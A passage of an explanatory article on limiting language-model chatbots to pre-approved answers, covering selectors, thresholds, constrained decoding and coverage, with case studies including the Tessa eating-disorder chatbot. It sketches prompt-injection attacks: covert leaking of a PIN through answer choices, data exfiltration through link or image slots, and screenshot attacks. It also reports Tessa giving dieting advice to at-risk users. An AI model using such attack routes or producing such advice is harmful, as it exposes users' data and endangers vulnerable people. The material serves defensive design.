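# Limiting a language model to approved answers by retrieval

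## How a system answers from a fixed set of approved texts

Some question-answering systems choose their replies from a collection of answers that people wrote or checked beforehand. They match each question to one of those answers and show it word for word. If nothing matches well enough, they show a fixed message such as "I don't know" or pass the user to a person. Museums have used this design since about 1990, and health services and customer-service lines use it now. Chatbots built on large language models have made the design more attractive, because it lets operators read every answer before users do, which they cannot do when a chatbot writes a new reply each time.

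### The parts and the order in which they work

The *approved set* is a collection of entries, each of which usually holds an identifier, an answer and at least one question it responds to. Yoon and Park (2026), in *Staged Linguistic Seeding*, describe a customer-service system with 319 entries, 90 for an automotive business and 229 for a consumer electronics business.

The *selector* scores each entry against the user's question. It may use retrieval, which searches the collection and ranks entries by how well they match, or relevance classification, which checks whether a given answer fits a given question. A system can also combine them by running a quick search first and then checking the few top-ranked entries more closely.

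The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the system may show an answer. If even the best entry scores lower, the system uses a *fallback*, which can be as simple as one fixed sentence. As its fallback, Yoon and Park's system can ask the caller to clarify, decline to answer, or hand the call to a person.

Last comes the *display*, which fetches the chosen text and puts it on the screen, or plays it if it is a recording. Write $s(q, a_i)$ for the score of answer $a_i$ on question $q$, and $t$ for the threshold. The whole rule is then

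$$k = \arg\max_i \, s(q, a_i), \qquad \text{show } a_k \text{ if } s(q, a_k) \ge t, \text{ otherwise the fallback.}$$

The selector needs to pass only the identifier $k$ to the display. In *Ethics for a Combined Human-Machine Dialogue Agent*, Artstein and Silver describe a museum system of this kind, whose selector takes the text of a visitor's question and returns the number of a video clip. They write that the software "cannot forge a new utterance".

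In this invented example, a pharmacy has approved five short answers about a tablet and set the threshold at 0.70.

| Approved answer | "Can I take this tablet with alcohol?" | "Can I take it while breastfeeding?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not drink alcohol while you are taking these tablets. | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 2. Swallow the tablet whole with a glass of water. | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 3. These tablets can make you drowsy. Do not drive until you know how they affect you. | 0.41 | 0.39 |
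| 4. If you miss a dose, wait until the next one is due. Do not take two at once. | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 5. Keep the tablets below 25 °C and out of the reach of children. | 0.12 | 0.21 |

For the question about alcohol, answer 1 has the highest score. 0.91 is above 0.70, so the selector passes on the number 1 and the user reads "Do not drink alcohol while you are taking these tablets." Answer 2 came a distant second, presumably because it also concerns taking a tablet with something. (The 0.91 need not mean a 91% chance that the answer is right. For this purpose it is just a number to compare with the other scores and with the threshold.)

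Nothing in the set deals with breastfeeding. The software cannot detect this directly; it has only the scores, and the best is 0.55. That is below the threshold, so the user sees the fallback, "I have no approved answer to that. Please ask your pharmacist." Someone has to write and approve this text too. If the pharmacy had set the threshold at 0.50, the software would have answered her question about taking the tablet while breastfeeding with "Swallow the tablet whole with a glass of water", which sounds like a yes. That would be a *wrong selection*, an approved answer shown unaltered for a question it does not fit.

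In New Dimensions in Testimony, visitors talk to recordings of Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor who recorded more than 1,700 statements for the system. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works. A speech recogniser turns the visitor's words into text, a classifier ranks the recordings, and a video player shows the top one if it clears a threshold that the software worked out from its training examples. If the top recording has already played within the last four turns, the system plays a lower-ranked one that also clears the threshold. If no recording clears the threshold, Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question. If the failures continue, he says that he doesn't know, then that he cannot answer, then he suggests another topic, and on the fifth failure he tells a story. Asking the visitor to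 repeat the question is often enough. *New Dimensions in Testimony Demonstration* (Artstein, Gainer and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a dialogue in which the recogniser turned "Have you ever met Hitler?" into "mermaid Hitler", the system played "Please repeat that", and the visitor's second attempt got the right recording.

In the earliest of these systems, visitors chose from a list of questions, so the software did not have to work out which answer they needed. In July 1990 a Los Angeles Times report, *Nixon Library Technology Lets Visitors 'Interview' Him*, described two touch screens at the new Nixon Library in California, where visitors could pick any of more than 280 questions and watch a stored video of the former president answering it. Traum and colleagues know of no earlier computer system of the kind and date it to the late 1980s. Its makers sometimes started with a clip and wrote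 a question to fit it. Ben Franklin's Ghost, which ran in Philadelphia from 2005 to 2007, still had visitors choose their questions from a book. When people can say or type whatever they like, the software has to select the answer and can get it wrong. Artstein and Silver draw this contrast between the Nixon screens and the Gutter recordings. Google later used a neural language model to select responses in Smart Reply, which by 2016 helped with a tenth of the replies that people sent from the mobile version of its Inbox email service. In South Africa, a three-person helpdesk for new and expecting mothers was getting more than 1,200 messages a day at peak times, according to IDinsight, an organisation that works with governments and non-profits. IDinsight built software that matched typed questions to expert-approved answers, and a later version uses large language models to do the matching.

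### What a language model does, and where it can stand

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, often a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. This process is called *generation*. The model never fetches a finished answer from a store of facts, and it has no separate procedure for producing true answers. *PatchLens* (2026), a work on explaining language models to non-experts, includes a quiz question about a model that has just produced a false statement. The correct choice is that the model predicted likely text, in the same way as when it produces true statements. The incorrect choices include a wrong database entry and a temporary glitch.

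The same probabilities can also rank replies that already exist. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, write the probability of a reply with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$ to an email $o$ as

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_m \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

A program can use a language model to generate a reply by picking tokens one after another, or to score a reply that somebody has already written by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. Google's engineers had a model that could do either, but they did not trust it to generate replies because a likely one might be "your the best!" or "Leave me alone". They instead built a set of replies from sentences that users often sent, and used the model to find the best reply in that set. They searched the set with a form of constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would lead outside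 the permitted texts at each step of generation. Human raters checked the set, but only for whether each reply belonged with others of the same meaning, which is a much weaker check than a nurse approving a sentence about medicines.

A language model in a question-answering system can therefore choose an approved answer, reword an answer that the selector has chosen, or write its own answer from documents that a search has found.

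IDinsight's tool, Ask A Question, has the model choose from approved texts. Its best-known user is MomConnect, the South African health department's service for mothers. Health professionals vetted a set of "content cards" for the service, and the government approved them. The tool finds the five cards most relevant to a question and returns their content unchanged (Ravinutala, 2024, *Why "Ask A Question"?*).

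An operator can also keep the approved answers but have a model reword them to be friendlier or less repetitive. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When LLMs Can't Help* with a chatbot that comments on people's food diaries. One of its fixed messages told users who had asked about too short a period, "I need 3 or more days for this". The model changed it to "Please allow at least 3 days for this", which tells the user to wait. More specific instructions to the model helped, and most of the 20 people who then compared the old and new messages preferred the new ones, but six still reported some difference in meaning. This may be tolerable for a food diary, but once a model has reworded an answer, the user no longer sees the text that was approved.

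In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the model's input along with the question, and the model writes its own answer from them. Developers often describe this as answering "only from approved content", a phrase that causes a lot of confusion. *EvidenT* (2026), for example, presents a company assistant that produces its final answer "using only the filtered and verified verbatim passages", but the model turns those passages into a new text, with a citation on each sentence. "Only" there describes what goes into the model, and the model can still add to its sources or distort them. In Yoon and Park's comparison, a second language model judged 7 to 13% of such answers to contain unsupported claims, even when the search had found the right entry.

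A system can match queries to a curated list of questions and still have a model write the answers. *Marcel* (2025), a university's assistant for students, matches each query to a curated question, much as a selector would, but uses the match only to choose which documents to give the model. The model then writes the answer, under an instruction to fall back on a refusal if the documents are insufficient, so even the refusal depends on the model following its instruction. *HybridRAG* (2026) comes closer to answering from fixed texts. It returns a stored answer, itself written by a model, when the match scores above a cut-off such as 0.9, and has a model write a new answer when the score is lower. The model therefore answers the questions that the stored material fits worst. In Ask A Question, according to Ravinutala, changing a single parameter turns on answers that a model summarises from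 the cards. "It answers from our approved cards" would be a natural description of the tool in either setting.

### Three separate questions

A system that answers from approved texts can be judged on whether unapproved text can reach the user, whether the approved text fits the question, and how many questions go unanswered. A system can do very well on one of these and badly on another, though people tend to group them all under "safe" or "accurate".

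The system's design determines whether unapproved text can appear. If the display can only copy entries from the approved set, it cannot show anything else, whatever the user asks and however poor the selector is. An engineer can check this by tracing every route by which text reaches the screen, without testing the system on a sample of users.

A true card on the wrong subject can mislead, as the tablet example did, so a system's matching accuracy has to be measured. Ravinutala promises "zero hallucinations and no misleading responses" from a tool that sends its cards unchanged. Sending cards unchanged does prevent hallucinations, if the word means text that a model made up, but it doesn't prevent misleading responses. Reach Digital Health, which runs the MomConnect service with the health department, reports in *The Power of Dialogue* that the service's matching accuracy is 83%. By the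 operator's own figure, then, about one match in six is wrong, in a service that had handled over 880,000 questions by 2025. A mother who receives several cards may still find the right one among them. Some mismatches are too subtle for the user to notice. When a visitor asked Gutter's recordings how he found food in the Warsaw ghetto, the system played a statement about buying food in the city before the ghetto existed. Artstein and Silver report that a historian watching the test noticed; most visitors presumably would not.

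A question can go unanswered because the approved set holds no fitting answer, or because a fitting answer exists but scores below the threshold. The share of users' questions that have a fitting answer is called *coverage*. Low coverage can be a large part of the problem in practice. Yoon and Park sorted 6,000 logged customer queries by rule and found that 59% called for a clarifying question, a refusal or a person rather than an answer. The exact share is uncertain, because a human and a language model relabelled a sample of 300 and their labels barely agreed with the rules.

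Traum and colleagues tested the Gutter system on 400 questions that all had a fitting recording, so missing recordings could not account for its errors. With the threshold set to send 20% of the questions to the fallback, the system played a fitting recording for almost two thirds of all the questions and a wrong one for 14 to 16%, depending on whether the selector worked from a typed transcript or from the output of Google's speech recogniser. When they raised the threshold to send 30% to the fallback, fitting recordings fell to just under 60% and wrong ones to 10 or 11%.

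## Making sure that only approved text can reach the user

The Gutter system could never play a sentence that Gutter had not spoken, however badly it chose its recordings. A simple proof shows why.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

Number the approved answers from 1 to $N$ and give the number 0 to the fallback. Write $a_k$ for the text under number $k$, $X$ for the set of everything a user could type, and $f$ for the selector, which turns any input into one of those numbers. A user who types $x$ sees $a_{f(x)}$, and

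$$f : X \to \{0, 1, \dots, N\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_{f(x)} \in \{a_0, a_1, \dots, a_N\} \ \text{ for every } x \in X.$$

Whatever $x$ is, $f(x)$ is a number from 0 to $N$, and the display can fetch only the $N+1$ texts with those numbers. This would hold even if the selector chose the number at random.

Restricting output to approved text is most useful when some users are hostile. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them instead of the operator's. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) recommends designs that restrict what a model can do after it reads text from outside. In the simplest of these, the model only translates each request into one of a few predefined actions, so an attacker who gains complete control of the model can still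 only choose among those actions.

They apply a similar idea to a chatbot that answers questions from medicine leaflets. The model finds the relevant passages and the program shows only those, so every word on the screen comes from the leaflet. A user could still persuade the model to leave out the contraindications, which are the reasons why some people should not take the medicine. Extracts are a problem even without such manipulation, because regulators approve a leaflet as a whole. A leaflet of 200 sentences contains 20,100 different unbroken runs of sentences, most of which nobody has ever read as an answer to a question. A fixed list of complete answers avoids this, because reviewers can read each entry exactly as users will see it.

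The proof holds only if the display copies text from the table without changing it. The system must also have no other way to send text to the user, such as an error message that quotes the model or a row of "suggested questions" that a model writes. Finally, someone must control changes to the table, so that the text under number 17 today is the text the reviewers read. If any of these conditions fails, the user could see unapproved text even if the selector works correctly.

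The fallback needs careful approval too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that in some jurisdictions a leaflet chatbot could cause legal trouble just by telling a user to ask a doctor, since this is medical advice that the leaflet doesn't contain. The pharmacy in the earlier example would have to put "Please ask your pharmacist" through the same legal check as everything else.

The lookup table controls what the program displays but, unlike training or fine-tuning, does not change the model's tendencies. A model that would write out a dangerous dose when asked would still do so after an operator installed it as a selector, but the program would not show that text to the user. In another product that displays the model's own text, the same request would still get the dangerous dose.

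### Four ways to connect a selector to the table

The most straightforward method is to use a separate classifier, which takes in the question and outputs only a score for each entry, so it can't write text of its own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sketch one for a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot. The developers list the requests that an honest customer might make. The program turns each new message into an *embedding* (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and carries out the listed request whose embedding is closest, if it is close enough. An attacker can craft a message whose embedding lands near the wrong request, but presumably every request on the list is safe to carry out. However, the chatbot also blocks honest requests that the developers didn't think of.

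They contrast retrieving approved answers with using a classifier only to decide whether a message is about furniture and then letting a language model write the reply. An attacker can get around the second design by asking about a sofa and something else in the same message. An operator could truthfully tell customers that "a classifier checks every message" with either design, but only the first limits replies to approved text.

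Alternatively, a language model can select the answer and return an identifier, such as a number or a short code. Ordinary code then looks up the model's output in the table. If the output matches an identifier, the program shows the text stored there. If the output is anything else (a code that doesn't exist, two codes, a paragraph of explanation), the program shows the fallback. This check makes $f$ a function into $\{0, \dots, N\}$.

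Model providers now offer features that make malformed identifiers rare. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer can supply a schema, a formal description of the permitted output, and the service will make the model's output match it. A schema can list up to 1,000 permitted identifiers. If it lists more than 250, they can total at most 15,000 characters, which is enough for codes but usually not for the answers themselves. A shop with 2,000 answers could instead require a whole number between 0 and 2,000, although OpenAI doesn't support these limits on numbers for fine-tuned models.

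The schema alone is not quite enough. OpenAI warns that output can fail to match it when the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches the length limit. A refusal arrives in a separate field, and the documentation suggests that developers might show it in their user interface. That is sensible for most products, but a system that promises only approved text should discard the refusal and show the fallback. Otherwise, users would see a sentence the model wrote in response to the most sensitive questions.

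OpenAI also notes that the model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it. If a user asks the pharmacy about football and the schema permits only the numbers 1 to 5, the model will probably return one of them. The list therefore needs a "none of these" entry, and the prompt should tell the model when to use it.

The remaining way to enforce the limit is constrained decoding, as in Google's Smart Reply. Kannan and colleagues arranged their replies in a *prefix tree*, where texts that begin alike share a path until they differ. If the set contains "I can do Tuesday" and "I can do Wednesday", the two replies share a path through "I can do" and then split. At each step the program lets the model continue only along branches that exist in the tree.

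They used the tree for speed. The number of model steps needed to score every reply in full is proportional to the size of the set. Scoring 10,000 replies of ten tokens each could take 100,000 steps per email. With the tree, the program ran a *beam search*, which kept only the best few openings at each step and extended those. Keeping 16 openings would take about 160 steps for a ten-token reply, however many replies the set held. The search found the same best reply as full scoring 93% of the time with 16 openings, and 99% with 128. A follow-up, *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), describes a system that still searched a fixed set.

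Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that if a program blocks tokens in this way, every output that reaches its end marker belongs to the permitted set. If the program hits a length limit before the end marker, the user gets only the beginning of an approved text. The pharmacy's third answer, for example, could be cut to "These tablets can make you drowsy", without the warning about driving. It is safer to look up the output in the table and display the stored copy, because an unfinished output will not match any entry and will trigger the fallback.

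Many developers use none of these and instead write something like "Reply only with one of the following approved answers" in the model's prompt, which does not enforce the restriction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decode-Time Grammars* that prompting and fine-tuning change the probabilities of tokens, while blocking removes tokens from the set that the program can pick. A good prompt may make an unapproved sentence so unlikely that the developer never sees one in a week of testing, but a user who wants one can keep rewording the request until it appears. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise class prompt engineering, training a model to resist attacks, and filtering its output with a second model as defences that help but guarantee nothing.

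A prompt can be combined with a check. The program compares the model's reply with the table, character by character, and shows the fallback unless it finds an exact match. This comparison guarantees that only approved text reaches the user, and the prompt only affects how often users see the fallback.

### When blocking picks a different answer from scoring

Constrained decoding can make a system choose a worse answer than the model's own probabilities support. Suppose a user asks "Can I have wine with these tablets?" and the approved set contains two answers. The probabilities in this example are invented.

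| Approved answer | First token | Rest of the text | Whole text | Share when blocking | Share when scoring whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You should take the tablets with food." | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| "Please do not drink alcohol with these tablets." | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

The model would begin its reply with "You" 2% of the time and with "Please" 1% of the time. No approved answer begins any other way, so the program blocks all other openings and rescales these two probabilities. "You" gets $0.02 / 0.03 \approx 0.67$. After "You", only one approved continuation exists, so the program rescales the probability of each later token to 1, however small it was. The model assigned a probability of only 0.01 that a reply beginning with "You" would go on to recommend food, but the rescaling discards this. The program therefore gives the answer about food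 two times out of three if it samples, and every time if it always takes the most likely permitted token.

Scoring the whole texts means multiplying the probabilities first. The answer about food gets $0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002$ and the answer about alcohol gets $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$, which is 98% of the total.

The five pharmacy answers in the earlier table begin with "Do", "Swallow", "These", "If" and "Keep". With plain blocking, the model's first word would therefore determine which answer the user gets, before the model had written anything about alcohol or driving.

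Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give a clearer example. The model assigns the same probability to every five-digit string of zeros and ones, and the permitted outputs are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each permitted string should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all replies start with 0 and 00000 is the only permitted string that does. In an example by Alpay and Senturk with two permitted strings, blocking gives one of them a probability of 0.4, while the model's own probabilities, restricted to permitted strings, give it about 0.06.

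The exact correction is to multiply each permitted token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to finish a permitted text after writing that token. In the example, this turns 0.02 and 0.01 back into 0.0002 and 0.009. Computing that chance is intractable for a programming language, which has infinitely many valid texts. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small model that they train on 1,000 unrestricted outputs for each grammar. Averaged over their grammars, the estimate brought the results four to five times closer to the correct probabilities than plain blocking did, and it took at most 1.25 times as long. They measured the gap by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. An alternative that corrects itself by repeated sampling ran up to 20 times slower than plain blocking.

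If there are only a few hundred approved answers, the program can score them all and needs no estimate. Beam search also avoids most of the problem, because it compares the running products of several openings. In the example, keeping two openings would be enough to select "Please". Single-token identifiers also help, because they leave no later tokens for the program to ignore.

Whole-text scoring favours replies that would suit almost any message. Kannan and colleagues had to add a penalty for these, after which "Yes!" dropped out of the ten best replies to a meeting invitation. Their model also rarely ranked refusals highly, so when the best replies included a yes but no refusal, the program ran a second search among only the negative replies and put one in third place.

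All of this affects how often the system selects the wrong approved answer, but it doesn't let unapproved text through. In both columns of the table, the shares of the approved answers add up to 1. But an operator who adopts constrained decoding for its guarantee may get more wrong answers than a plain classifier would have given, and a check that only looks for unapproved text would not detect them.

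### How much a choice can convey

A selector that cannot write can still communicate by choosing. One choice among $N$ answers and a fallback carries at most

$$\log_2(N+1) \text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For 2,000 answers this is about 11 bits. For comparison, if a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and no restrictions, each single token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so one free word can convey more than an entire approved reply. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of count to measure how much freedom a set of blocking rules leaves. They add up the logarithm of the number of permitted tokens at each step, which comes to zero for a text that is completely fixed.

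The system can produce $(N+1)^T$ different sequences of replies in a conversation of $T$ turns. With $N = 2{,}000$ answers, that is about four million sequences for two turns and about $10^{33}$ for ten. Reviewers can read 2,000 answers but not four million pairs, so they have approved the individual answers and not the conversations that somebody could assemble from them.

Approved answers can still convey unapproved claims, and how easily this happens depends on the answers. If the set includes "Yes." and "No.", a user can get the system to assert or deny anything that fits in a question, even though both words passed review. A set of 26 entries with one letter each could spell out any text. Long answers that name their own subject are much harder to misuse, because "Do not drink alcohol while you are taking these tablets" means roughly the same thing after any question.

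The number of approved answers also limits how fast a system can leak secrets. Suppose that a bank lets its selector see a customer's file, and an attacker gains control of the selector through prompt injection. The attacker could have the selector use each approved answer as a code for a different value. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so two replies from a set of 2,000 would be enough to reveal it, even though both would be approved sentences about opening hours or card fees. The obvious remedy is to keep private data away from the selector, which rarely needs anything beyond the question and the approved set.

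### How systems lose the guarantee

Usually nobody decides to give the guarantee up. A developer adds something useful, and one of the assumptions behind the proof stops being true.

Rewording, as in the food-diary chatbot, is the plainest case, because the display no longer copies its text from the table.

Unapproved text can also reach the user through a slot that a program fills in, such as the date in "Your order will arrive on [date]". A reviewer could in principle read every version of the answer if the slot can take 50 values, but not if it takes free text. For example, a reviewer may approve "Thank you, [name], we have received your message" and forget that users choose their own names. A user could then enter an insult to the company as a name and post a picture of the reply, a version of what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a screenshot attack.

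Requiring a slot to hold the right kind of thing doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues had models write database queries in which the slot for a column's name accepted anything shaped like a name, and in one test all 90 queries named a column that didn't exist. In a similar task with program code, the open slot allowed 32,451 different tokens at its first step. When they restricted the slots to names that existed at that point in the program, the invented names disappeared. An operator can likewise fill the slots in approved answers only from a closed list.

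An approved answer can contain a link to text that nobody has approved. Even if reviewers checked the page behind "See our current dosage advice here", someone else can rewrite it later without changing the approved sentence. To prevent this, the operator has to link to a fixed copy of the page or send every change to it through review. Slots inside links are worse, since a model that can write part of a web address can put a user's data into it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how such an address can pass the data to an attacker when the user clicks on it. If the address belongs to an image, the user doesn't need to click, because the chat window sends the request when it loads the image.

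A proof that only approved text can reach the user does not cover the system's tool calls. Customer-service chatbots increasingly file returns and cancel orders, and a system could cancel the wrong order and then show the approved message "We have cancelled your order". For actions, an operator needs a separate list of what the system may do and a check that it is acting on the right customer's account.

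A generative fallback, as in the hybrid system described earlier, leaves the approved answers unchanged but adds a second source of text. Streaming, which shows output while the model is still producing it, can also let unapproved text reach the user, because the user may read the words before the code has checked them.

If anyone with a password can edit a stored answer after it is approved, the system can display text that no reviewer has seen, even though the software hasn't changed. Operators can guard against this by recording a fingerprint (a short code that changes if any character in the text does) for each answer when it is approved, and displaying only answers whose fingerprints match the recorded ones.

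The operator could catch most of these failures by logging everything the system shows and having a program flag any line that isn't in the approved set, word for word. The program doesn't have to judge whether the text was harmful, so it can check every reply. But this helps the people who approved the answers only if they can see the log, which is far from certain when another company runs the software.

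### Tessa, 2022 and 2023

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, lost control of a chatbot in roughly this way. Researchers at several universities, including Washington University in St. Louis and Stanford, had built the chatbot, Tessa, with funding from NEDA to help prevent eating disorders. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), the researchers wrote a decision tree of answers to questions about body image, weight and food, and tested the chatbot in a clinical trial. In February 2022 NEDA began offering it to website visitors it considered at risk, but not to those who seemed to have an eating disorder already. A company, Cass, ran the software for NEDA free of charge.

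Psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the research team behind the chatbot Tessa, said that by design it "couldn't go off the rails". Her team had written all its responses in advance because they thought AI wasn't ready for people at risk of eating disorders (WYSU, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023).

Later in 2022 Cass upgraded its chatbots, including Tessa. The upgrade included what the company's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called an "enhanced question and answer feature", which used a generative model and could write new responses. The chatbots still had scripts, but these were no longer the only source of text.

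The trouble became public at the end of May 2023. NEDA was closing its telephone helpline, and its chief executive, Liz Thompson, had written to volunteers in March about a move towards Tessa. She later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant the chatbot to replace the helpline's staff. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder since childhood, read the news and tried Tessa. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its reply included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for more, its advice was that she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Maxwell said that a focus on losing weight feeds an eating disorder, even though such advice might sound harmless to most people.

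According to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023), NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's account, then deleted its statement when evidence appeared. It took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell had sent screenshots and less than a week after the plan for the helpline had become news (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Cass said that the coverage had brought many people to the site, where they repeatedly asked the chatbot about weight loss. This may well explain why the problem surfaced that weekend and not months before, but it is a poor defence, because people could be expected to ask about weight on an eating-disorder website.

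Rauws and Thompson disagreed about who had authorised the change. Rauws said that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Thompson said that NEDA had not been told about it, would not have approved it, and had believed Tessa was still running on the original closed system. These statements could both be true if the contract allowed upgrades without notice. In that case, NEDA had agreed to terms that allowed Tessa's main safety property to be removed without telling NEDA.

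Cass had safeguards. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that the generative feature drew only on authoritative sources, that its answers carried disclaimers, and that in the weight-loss exchange the chatbot had recommended seeing a healthcare provider. He also said that the company could correct flaws in under an hour once users reported them. Some of these measures may have made bad text less likely or less harmful, but they do not replace having a psychologist read the text before it reaches the user.

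An earlier complaint is harder to interpret. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating-disorder organisation, received advice from Tessa to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps. NEDA passed her screenshots on, and the wording soon disappeared. Rauws said the wording came from Tessa's "pre-scripted language" and had nothing to do with generative AI. But Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it or that it belonged to the program they had designed, as WYSU also reports.

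Both of them could be right if someone outside the research team had added to the scripts. The display would then have shown a stored text, as intended, and the failure would lie in who could edit the table. If Rauws was mistaken, the generative feature had probably produced the advice, seven months before Maxwell's conversation. The distinction matters for preventing a repeat, because locking the scripts would stop unauthorised edits but would not stop a generative model from producing such advice. Ostroff thought it made no difference to the people who read the advice.

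Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, doubt that Tessa was ever rule-based. They quote a description of the chatbot as having a "proprietary AI algorithm" for "nuanced responses", and they point to inappropriate replies in an earlier study. The replies are weak evidence, since a program limited to scripts can also answer inappropriately by picking the wrong one. The algorithm is a better reason for doubt, but it might only have chosen among scripts. "Rule-based" describes how a system selects its replies, and "pre-programmed" describes where the text comes from. A chatbot can therefore use AI to select replies whose wording is entirely fixed. Sharp and colleagues' warning against assuming that a chatbot's trial results still hold after a software upgrade is better supported, because researchers had tested one version of Tessa and by May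 2023 visitors were talking to another.

Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all of its content. Revalidation would deal with scripts like the one Ostroff had seen, but NEDA would also have needed control over software changes, or at least a log of what Tessa was showing people, to keep the next upgrade from adding a new source of text.

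## Writing the approved answers and measuring their coverage

A locked table keeps unreviewed text away from users, but it is little use if it doesn't answer their questions. Experts aren't very good at predicting what users will ask. Before Pinchas Gutter was filmed in 2014, specialists in Holocaust history, trauma and museum teaching helped draw up a list of 99 questions that his recordings should address. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) compared the list with 738 things that people later said to the recordings. About 29% matched a question on the list, 42% were other questions, and the rest were remarks such as "thank you", so the experts had foreseen about four in ten of the actual questions.

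Teams that build approved sets usually work in rounds. They collect questions from real people, group those that one answer can cover, and write and review an answer for each group. Then they test the set with new users and write answers for the questions it missed. If the facts can change, each answer needs an owner and a date after which the system stops showing it.

### Collecting and grouping the questions

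Records of past questions are a good place to start. The makers of a Korean chatbot for chemotherapy patients with a long-term catheter chose its six themes from records of earlier consultations, according to *User Experiences of a Chatbot for Supporting the Self-Management*. A team without such records has to ask people what they want to know. For a chatbot for young Nigerians living with HIV, Martin, Pande and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-specific Embeddings for Question-Answering Systems*, took questions from 23 representatives of the future users and from counsellors who knew what their clients asked. They collected more than 400 questions on 15 topics, in English and Nigerian Pidgin. Some came from ChatGPT, which is an easy way to get more questions but doesn't establish that anybody asks them.

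Two questions belong in the same group if one answer would serve both. Artstein and colleagues' annotators used roughly this rule to match what people said to the experts' list. In the pharmacy example, "Can I have wine with these?" and "Is one beer OK?" can share the answer about alcohol. Questions about pregnancy and breastfeeding can share an answer only if the advice is the same, and that answer should mention both.

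Deciding how far to take the grouping is harder. General answers are quicker to write and check, and a selector has fewer of them to confuse. Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer that shows only prewritten answers, originally gave a general answer about breast cancer when it recognised that term but could not match the question. Several test users disliked this, so the team removed the general answers (Siglen, Vetti and colleagues, *Ask Rosa*, 2021). But with specific answers, Rosa mixed up questions about BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which inherited mutations raise the risk of these cancers, because the questions differed by a single character. When a question matched two entries, the software picked one at random.

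The team dealt with this by re-examining every answer about the two genes. A writer could also put the advice for both genes in one answer, clearly labelled. The selector then couldn't pick the wrong gene, but everyone would have more to read. Splitting an answer is probably worthwhile only when the advice differs, the combined text would be too long, and the selector can tell the questions apart.

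### Writing answers that need no introduction

Since the system displays an approved answer with nothing added, the answer has to make sense on its own. It should read "Take these tablets only with food" rather than "Only with food", though the shorter version might be fine as a pharmacist's reply. If a user who had asked about driving got the full sentence, she would see at once that it didn't address her question, whereas "Only with food" might make her wonder whether she should eat before driving.

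The same issue arose in filming Gutter, because Stephen Smith, who knew him well, did most of the interviewing, and people who know each other leave things out. The team therefore had strangers, including children aged 8 to 12, conduct some sessions. Even so, no clip directly answered "Where do you live now?", which four visitors asked in exactly those words. Gutter had mentioned his home in several clips, and a person writing a reply could have taken the fact from a longer story. But the system could only play whole clips, so it needed a new one, in which he says that he lives in Toronto.

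Questions based on a mistaken assumption also need answers. Several visitors assumed that Gutter had emigrated to the United States, so the team recorded an answer in which he corrects this.

A genetic counsellor wrote Rosa's answers, a clinical geneticist approved every one, and an educator worked on tone and layout to prevent misunderstandings. The medical check should come last, or be repeated after any edit, because even a small edit to improve the tone can change the meaning, as it did in the food-diary chatbot.

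The set of answers then has to be tested by people who had no part in making it. Martin and colleagues tested their HIV chatbot on the user representatives who had supplied questions for it. The testers said it had understood 95 of their 126 questions, but people outside the group would probably have found more gaps.

### The two rounds of Gutter recordings

Artstein and colleagues could film Gutter in only two rounds because each required bringing him from Toronto to a studio in Los Angeles. For the first, they combined the experts' list with questions meant to draw out particular stories and 746 questions that an audience, mostly students aged 12 to 19, had written on cards at an event in New Jersey. Over five days in March 2014, they recorded 1,420 clips, some several minutes long and some just "yes" or "no".

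In the test that followed, about 120 people talked to Gutter's image on a screen while trained operators, usually hidden from view, picked reply clips by hand from 16 pages of buttons. This "Wizard of Oz" test let the team find out what people would ask before it had software that could select replies well enough to hold a conversation. The team collected 1,294 utterances addressed to Gutter, and two of the operators then looked for a direct answer to each utterance and to each of the earlier questions.

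| Source of the questions | Total | Direct answer | No direct answer | Answer to part only | Not checked |
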